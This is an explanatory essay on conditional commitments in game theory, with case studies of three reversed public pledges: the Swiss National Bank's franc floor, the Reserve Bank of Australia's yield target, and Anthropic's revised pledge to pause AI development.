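Suppose a footbridge costs 600 and is worth 10 to each of 100 households. If each household promises to pay 8, it risks paying for a bridge that nobody builds. Under an assurance contract, each household that signs pays 8, but only if at least 75 sign. A household that signs loses nothing if the plan fails and gains 2 if it succeeds. The same arrangement would help Calliope in the stag hunt, because she could commit to hunting stag on the condition that Artemis was bound to do so too.

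The contract removes the fear of contributing alone, but not the temptation to let others pay. If 75 other households have signed, one that stays out gets the bridge for nothing and gains 10 instead of 2. The organiser can remove that temptation by requiring all 100 to sign and charging them 6 each, but then a single refusal stops the bridge. Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variant in 1998, the *dominant assurance contract*, in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if the plan fails. If all 100 must sign and the payment is 1, a household that signs gains 4 if everyone else signs and 1 if somebody doesn't, so it does better by signing in either case. The organiser then has to pay only if it has misjudged how much the bridge is worth to people.

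Governments use similar thresholds in treaties. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it, although the United States had stayed out. The threshold only determined when the treaty could take effect, and didn't stop Canada from giving notice of withdrawal in 2011.

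### Lawyers who recognise each other

A simple promise to cooperate fails in the prisoner's dilemma. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that the players can cooperate even in a single round if each can make a commitment that depends on the other's.

One example is a divorce settlement in which the husband and wife can each hire a lawyer or act for themselves. A spouse without a lawyer chooses whether to be cooperative or aggressive. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. The lawyers know each other's types. The table shows the wife's payoffs, using the numbers from Susan and Roberto's joint project.

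| Her choice | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates without a lawyer | He is aggressive without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Tough lawyer | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Cooperate without a lawyer | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Be aggressive without a lawyer | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Whichever lawyer he hires, she does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other. The same is true for him, so both can hire flexible lawyers and get 7 each. If he switches to a tough lawyer, hers becomes aggressive and he gets 6. He loses her cooperation in the same round, rather than in later rounds as he would in a repeated game.

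The lawyers respond to each other's type rather than each other's actions, which avoids circular commitments. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Similarly, if one player in a prisoner's dilemma commits to matching the other player's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. A newspaper could avoid this problem by accepting only advertisements that set a specific price in response to every other permitted advertisement.

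Kalai and colleagues prove that commitments of this kind can support any average payoffs possible in a two-player game, as long as each player gets at least what the other can't prevent them from getting. Suppose two people can each fight for an item or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Tossing a coin for the 10 would give each person 5 on average, but neither trusts the other to toss it.

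So each submits a plan and a secret number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, their devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. She gets the item if the result is below a half, and otherwise he does. For instance, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, so she gets it. As long as one of them picks a number completely at random, the other can't influence the odds. If the plans differ, both fight, so anyone who submits a different plan gets at most 2.

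The theorem shows what is possible but can't be used to predict which outcome people will choose. The same devices also support the equilibrium in which both always fight, so people still have to talk and agree on a plan. The outcome may also be bad for other people. Kalai and colleagues point out that if every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, each does best to charge the monopoly price, because a shop that cuts its price can no longer win customers from the others.

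### Checking the other side's commitment

A flexible lawyer is useful only if she can recognise another one. If the husband hires a tough lawyer who passes for flexible with probability *e*, he gets 8 when the deception works and 6 when it fails, for an average of 6 + 2*e*. An honest arrangement gives him 7, so he does better by deceiving if it works more than half the time. If nobody can observe the lawyers' types, the wife's lawyer has nothing to respond to. Kalai and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether hiring an agent can change the outcome of a game when the other side can't see the agent's instructions.

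Computer programs could make conditional commitments easier to check. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it will also defect against a program that behaves identically but is written differently.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) builds on a more forgiving program by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability, this program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. A program that always defects can exploit this slightly, but if the probability is 5 per cent, it gets only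 6.1 on average in the example, compared with the 7 it would get by cooperating.

Private information makes agreement harder, because people may need to reveal things that the other side could use against them. Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that conditional commitments can then achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least their guaranteed minimum and no reason to misrepresent what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the condition about misrepresentation by also letting players decide whether to disclose verifiable information based on the other side's commitments.

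In their example, two countries dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 10. The second country's army is either strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. The first country thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the army is strong. The first country does best to offer 20, which only a weak opponent accepts, so a strong opponent fights and gets 60 on average. A strong opponent could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country would then attack.

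With conditional disclosure, the second country admits the inspectors only if the first has committed itself not to exploit the weak point and to offer 70 to a strong opponent and 30 to a weak one. The second country then gets 70 instead of 60 if it is strong and 30 instead of 20 if it is weak. The first country's average rises from 44 to 46 because there is no war. If the second country could show its army without exposing the weak point, it wouldn't need the condition. It would show its army if it were strong, and the first country would conclude from a refusal that it was weak.

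This requires each side to verify that the other's information is genuine and that the other will act as it has committed to. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this. Even programs that can show their code must prove that they will run that code, and showing it may expose private information. One proposal is to let copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure system that releases only the agreed results.

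### Conditions that merely excuse a breach

A pledge that depends on other people's conduct can sustain cooperation, or it can just give the announcer an excuse. In the divorce, the wife's pledge, "I will cooperate if you do," works because the husband loses 1 if he makes her lawyer turn aggressive. Her release from the commitment hurts the person who triggers it, so he has a reason to cooperate.

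Suppose a supplier pledges to hold its price unless a competitor raises its own. The competitor gains if the supplier becomes more expensive, so this condition gives it an extra reason to raise its price. Customers lose, although they did nothing to trigger the release and can't prevent it. The supplier may have a good reason for the clause, since higher prices elsewhere could mean that everyone's costs have risen. In that case, the clause serves as a rough measure of costs, but it doesn't discourage competitors from raising prices.

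The number of people who can trigger the release also matters. If the supplier has ten competitors and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of raising its price in a given year, at least one will do so, and free the supplier to raise its own price, in about 52 per cent of years. A competitor that wants the supplier to hold its price also has less reason to hold its own, because at least one of the other nine would release the supplier in 48 per cent of years anyway.

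## Three public pledges whose makers' interests changed

The supplier's customers know what it would gain by breaking its pledge in each kind of year, but audiences of real pledges have to work this out from speeches, accounts and market prices, and they usually find out too late. Two central banks and an AI company left enough of a record to reconstruct what each promised, what supported the promise, what changed, who could have stopped the reversal and what losses it caused.

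A reversal can be a broken promise, a forecast that proved wrong, or the use of a condition written into the pledge. The three cases include all of these, and the Australian case includes more than one.

### The Swiss franc floor

In the summer of 2011, investors worried about the euro area's debts bought Swiss francs for safety. The euro had been worth about 1.50 francs in 2009, but that August it fell almost to one franc, which made Swiss exports much more expensive abroad. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would "no longer tolerate" a rate below 1.20 francs. It said it would enforce this minimum "with the utmost determination" and was prepared to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities". The announcement gave no end date and no conditions for abandoning the minimum.

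The bank could keep this promise for as long as it liked, because it was stopping the franc from rising and could create the francs it needed to buy euros. A central bank that props up a falling currency has to sell foreign reserves, which can run out. Investors who understood this had little to gain by betting against the floor, and for long periods the announcement was enough to hold it. The bank bought foreign currency worth 188 billion francs in 2012, when fears about the euro were at their worst, and none in 2013.

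But a bank that can buy foreign currency without limit may not want to. No law fixed the rate, and the bank had posted no bond that it would forfeit by ending the floor. The nearest thing to a penalty was the loss it could take on its own foreign currency, which was worth about 500 billion francs by the end of 2014, roughly three-quarters of Switzerland's yearly output. If ending the floor cut their value by a tenth, the bank would lose 50 billion francs.

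Ending the floor would cause losses on the bank's euro holdings, which gave it a reason to keep the floor, but only if it could do so permanently. If the floor had to end some day, the bank had a reason to end it sooner, because its holdings and the potential loss would grow as it bought more euros. If it bought another 100 billion francs' worth at 1.20 and the euro later settled at 1.05, it would lose 12.5 billion francs on those purchases alone.

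From the middle of 2014 the euro fell against the dollar as the European Central Bank moved towards the large bond purchases it announced on 22 January 2015. The floor pulled the franc down with the euro, which gave Swiss exporters some relief in dollar markets. The floor was doing less good and was about to become more expensive to defend. Thomas Jordan, the Swiss National Bank's chairman, later said that keeping it would have required buying around 100 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in January alone.

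The bank's public statements didn't change. On 18 December it repeated its pledge to enforce the minimum rate with the utmost determination and to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities. On 12 January its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that the minimum rate had to remain the cornerstone of monetary policy. On 15 January the bank dropped the minimum rate without warning and called it an "exceptional and temporary measure".

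Danthine's assurance was not self-signalling, because a bank wants investors to believe in its floor whether it means to keep the floor or drop it on Thursday. If the bank had hinted at dropping it, anyone could have sold the bank a million euros at 1.20 and bought them back at 1.00 afterwards, making 200,000 francs at its expense. Investors should therefore have learned nothing from the assurance, but they seem to have trusted the floor. In *Toward Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap* (2016), Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind found from the prices of currency options that markets had not anticipated the decision.

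The three members of the bank's Governing Board chose the reversal, and nobody else could have stopped it. The Swiss constitution makes the bank independent, and the law forbids it to take instructions from the government. This kind of delegation keeps politicians from making a central bank break its promises, but it gives nobody the power to hold the bank to a promise it wants to drop.

Within minutes the euro fell below 0.90 francs on some trading platforms, then settled near parity. Swiss shares lost almost 9 per cent that day. The currency broker Alpari UK became insolvent, and its American competitor FXCM, whose clients owed it about $225 million, needed a $300 million emergency loan. The Swiss National Bank lost 50 billion francs in the first half of 2015 and 23 billion over the whole year. Swiss consumer prices fell by 1.1 per cent that year.

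The bank also kept buying foreign currency after it dropped the floor, to slow the franc's rise. It bought 86 billion francs' worth in 2015, some of it before the exit, and another 67 billion in 2016. These figures suggest that leaving reduced the bank's purchases by less than the pace of buying in January had implied. They don't show that leaving was a mistake, because nobody knows how much the bank would have bought if it had kept the floor.

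The bank broke a promise by the definitions used here. It had made an unconditional public statement about what it would do, others had relied on it, and it withdrew the statement without notice. The bank argues that an emergency measure can't last for ever and that announcing the exit in advance would have been ruinous. That is a fair answer to a firm that signed ten-year contracts assuming the euro would stay at 1.20, but it is less satisfying for an exporter who left a January invoice in euros because of what Danthine said on the Monday.

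Outsiders also can't tell how far the fear of losses drove the decision. In *Reverse Speculative Attacks* (2016), Amador, Bianchi and colleagues argue that a central bank worried about its balance sheet may abandon such a floor, and that investors who expect this will buy the currency, leading the bank to abandon the floor sooner. The Swiss episode fits their model, but the bank attributed its decision to the diverging policies of the large central banks, and the timing fits that explanation just as well.

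### The Australian yield target

On 19 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.25 per cent. It also set a target of about 0.25 per cent for the yield on three-year government bonds. That November it lowered both figures to 0.10 per cent. A bond's *yield* is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. The yield falls when the price rises, so the bank could hold the yield down by buying bonds.

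The three-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect over the three years. If they expect 0.10 per cent for two years and 1 per cent in the third, the yield should be about 0.40 per cent. A target of 0.10 per cent therefore makes sense only if the cash rate will stay at that level for all three years. By buying bonds at that yield, the bank risked money on its view of when rates would rise.

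The Board also gave guidance in words. It promised not to raise the cash rate until inflation was "sustainably within the 2 to 3 per cent target range", and from February 2021 it added that it did not expect this to happen "until 2024 at the earliest". The first statement was a conditional Odyssean promise and the second was a Delphic forecast of when the condition would be met, but many borrowers and journalists remembered only the date.

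The prospect of financial losses supported the guidance, as did the Board's reputation. If the bank raised rates early, it would lose money on its bonds and on the A$188 billion it had lent commercial banks for three years at very low fixed rates. As in Switzerland, though, such losses are a weaker penalty for a central bank than for a firm, because a central bank doesn't exist to make money.

The economy then recovered much faster than the bank had forecast. In July 2021 the Board decided to keep its target on the bond maturing in April 2024 rather than move it to a later one. On 27 October new figures showed underlying inflation of 2.1 per cent, inside the target range for the first time in about six years. Investors began to sell the April 2024 bond. The bank had bought A$1 billion of it the previous Friday to defend the target, but now it bought nothing and gave no explanation. Within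 days the yield was above 0.5 per cent, more than five times the target.

The Board dropped the target at its next meeting, on 2 November. The governor, Philip Lowe, still thought it plausible that the cash rate would not rise before 2024, and said two weeks later that the latest data did not warrant a rise in 2022. The Board raised the rate on 3 May 2022, and by June 2023 it had reached 4.10 per cent.

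The Board's nine members, who included the governor and the head of the Treasury, could have kept the target. The law lets the government overrule the bank, but no government has ever used that power, and this one had no reason to. By November 2021 borrowers still wanted three-year rates at 0.10 per cent, but they had no vote on the target, and hardly anyone in office still wanted the same.

The direct cost to bondholders was modest. A rise in yield of half a percentage point lowers the price of a bond with two and a half years left by about 1.2 per cent, although investors who had borrowed to buy bonds lost a larger share of their own money. In its June 2022 review of the target, the bank called the exit "disorderly" and accepted that it had damaged the bank's reputation. The bank lost A$36.7 billion in the year to June 2022, which left it with negative equity of A$12.4 billion, but most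 of that loss came from a separate and much larger programme of bond purchases, not from the yield target.

Borrowers had more at stake. A household that borrowed A$500,000 over 30 years at a variable rate of 3 per cent would pay about A$2,110 a month. If its rate rose to 7 per cent, matching the rise in the cash rate, it would pay about A$3,330. In November 2022 Lowe told a Senate committee that he was sorry if people had acted on what the bank said and now regretted it. The government didn't renew his term when it ended in 2023, but it was also reorganising the bank, and the guidance was only one of the complaints against him.

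This was mostly a forecasting error. When the Board raised the cash rate, consumer prices had risen by 5.1 per cent in a year and underlying inflation was 3.7 per cent. Inflation had passed through the target range without settling in it, but the pledge could not reasonably be read as a promise to wait for it to come back down. The Board applied its condition more or less as written, but the date proved wrong.

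The yield target is a harder case. The bank had said that it expected to keep the target until there was progress towards its goals for employment and inflation. By November 2021 there had been progress, so ending the target was within its terms. But for several days before it ended the target, the bank did not intend to enforce it, although it could have, and told nobody. This was a brief breach, and the investors who lost most from it had expected the bank to buy bonds on the Thursday, as it had the previous Friday.

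In its November 2022 review of its guidance, the bank accepted that many people had heard the date as a commitment. The yield target probably encouraged them to. Forecasters normally lose little if they are wrong, but the bank was buying billions of dollars' worth of bonds at prices that made sense only if its forecast was right.

Australia's experience is weak evidence of whether a central bank would keep an Odyssean promise once it had a reason to break it, because the condition released the Board before such a reason arose. A test would have required inflation to stay just below 2 per cent while house prices or some other problem made the Board want higher rates.

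### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, an American AI company, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary plan for avoiding catastrophes, such as somebody using a model to build a biological weapon. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models' abilities outpaced the safeguards. Anthropic later called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

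Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund trace how it broadened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

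Reputation was the main thing holding Anthropic to its pledge. The company posted no bond, and no outsider could veto a change. Many people still relied on the pledge. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

Anthropic had already dropped part of its original policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had promised to define the fourth level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the third. The company then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the 2023 policy and set out capability thresholds for the next level.

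By early 2026 the pledge was close to becoming a burden for Anthropic. On 10 February the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Some of the security measures required at later thresholds would have had to withstand attempts at theft by governments. Meanwhile, rivals were releasing strong models, and regulation that might have bound all of the companies had been slow to arrive.

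Two weeks later the company replaced the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay its own work in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has a clear lead, and this promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched.

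| Situation when adequate safeguards aren't ready | Version 2 | Version 3.0, for "highly capable" models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | pause | delay while it believes the lead is significant |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | pause | delay until it matches them |
| Some rival lacks them, and Anthropic has no clear lead | pause, unless it invokes the escape clause | no duty to delay |

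Competition makes the last row the likely one. It resembles the supplier's promise to hold its price unless a competitor raises its own, because a single careless rival can release the company. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and how good its rivals' safeguards are. The second row may do some good, since rivals gain if Anthropic has to wait for its safeguards and so have a reason to show that theirs are strong, although all of them have to do so.

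The first of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change was that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it argued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

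The other reason is that the old rules distorted the company's judgement. Reaching a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't reached one. This is a serious problem, and a common one when those who make a pledge also judge whether its conditions are met. But it is at least as good a reason to give that judgement to somebody else as to remove the consequence. The new policy requires outside review of the company's risk reports only in narrow circumstances, and Anthropic says that no well-established organisations yet exist for such work.

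In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered the charge of bad faith. He expected people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They reason that a company unable to finish its safeguards in time could pause and fall behind, or it could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. The third option, which they think is best, was to drop the pledge openly and replace it. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and must now publish regular risk reports and a list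 of safety goals. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic will be assessing its own work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both among AI companies and with governments. By his summary, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The promise to pause was meant for a time when rivals were pressing ahead, since a company that loses little by pausing hardly needs such a promise, and it was already clear in 2023 that such a time would probably come. In a second post, Mowshowitz described the new policy as a plan of action that contains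 no real commitments.

The two sides differ partly over what a lone pause would achieve. If it would only let less careful companies take the lead, keeping the pledge would defeat its purpose. Williams and Freund accept that danger, but they think a pause would also have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments to act. Nobody can check this, because no pause happened.

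They disagree less about how credible the pledge had been. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, perceptive observers lost little assurance in February 2026 because they had never had much. Less perceptive observers had been relying on a weaker pledge than they thought. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it, which seems to me the critics' strongest argument.

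Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board could therefore have refused. The trust could object but not veto, and the people outside the company who relied on the pledge had no part in the decision.

### Revisions and a delay after February 2026

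Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added a statement, included in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require a pause. This describes the company's present attitude and doesn't commit it to anything. It also changed the policy that month to let the trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which strengthens the checks a little.

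The company also rewrote the definition of "highly capable" twice. Under the July version, its models qualify if they could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold had proved difficult to define, which is believable. But the company still both defines and measures the threshold on which its promises to delay depend.

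In November the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The Associated Press reported the estimate in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI, 2026). METR used a different measure from the one in the policy, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, though it suggests that the question is no longer remote.

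On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

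No rule required the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, so it was not a result of the old pledge. It is some evidence that the company will accept a cost for safety without being bound to. The size of the cost is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that there were also rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking.

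Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only the announcer can judge whether the condition in this new announcement has been met. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Anthropic would realise that it could no longer build AI safely. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also promised in its October roadmap to produce a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

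The accounts offer little clear evidence that dropping the pledge hurt Anthropic. Nine months later the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. Some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. But Nolan links the researchers' departures mainly to Anthropic's part in speeding up self-improving AI, so they should not all be attributed to the change of policy.

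Anthropic withdrew a promise after others had relied on it, which counts here as breaking it. The company had made no forecast that failed. It could have invoked a condition that might have excused it, but it rewrote the policy instead. The breach is milder than the Swiss one because the company announced the change openly, with its reasons, and did so before any model had forced the choice. That timing also means nobody will know the answer to the main question, which is whether the company would have paused under the old policy if the safeguards had fallen short.

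### Pledges that held

This section includes these three cases because something went wrong in each, so they are a poor guide to how often pledges fail. Suppose 20 out of 100 pledges fail. If scholars write about ten of the failures and four of the pledges that held, their readers will conclude that about 70 per cent of pledges fail.

Denmark is one of the neglected cases. Its central bank has kept the krone at a nearly fixed rate since the 1980s, first against the German mark and then against the euro. When the Swiss central bank abandoned its floor, investors bet that Denmark would abandon its fixed rate next and bought kroner. The Danish central bank cut its interest rate four times in under three weeks, to −0.75 per cent, and bought foreign currency worth about 275 billion kroner in January and February 2015. The government temporarily stopped selling bonds. The exchange rate held, and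 investors who had bet against it sold their kroner later that year.

The Danish bank faced a similar temptation in the same month and kept its word. Comparing the two banks doesn't show why, because they differed in several ways. The Danish pledge was more than 30 years old and rested on a formal agreement with the European Central Bank, and the krone was not especially expensive when the pressure began.

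In 2012 the European Central Bank announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of troubled governments' bonds if those governments accepted certain conditions. Investors stopped selling the bonds, and the bank never bought any under the programme. The bank didn't break its pledge, but it never had to decide whether to honour it, so the record doesn't show what it would have done.
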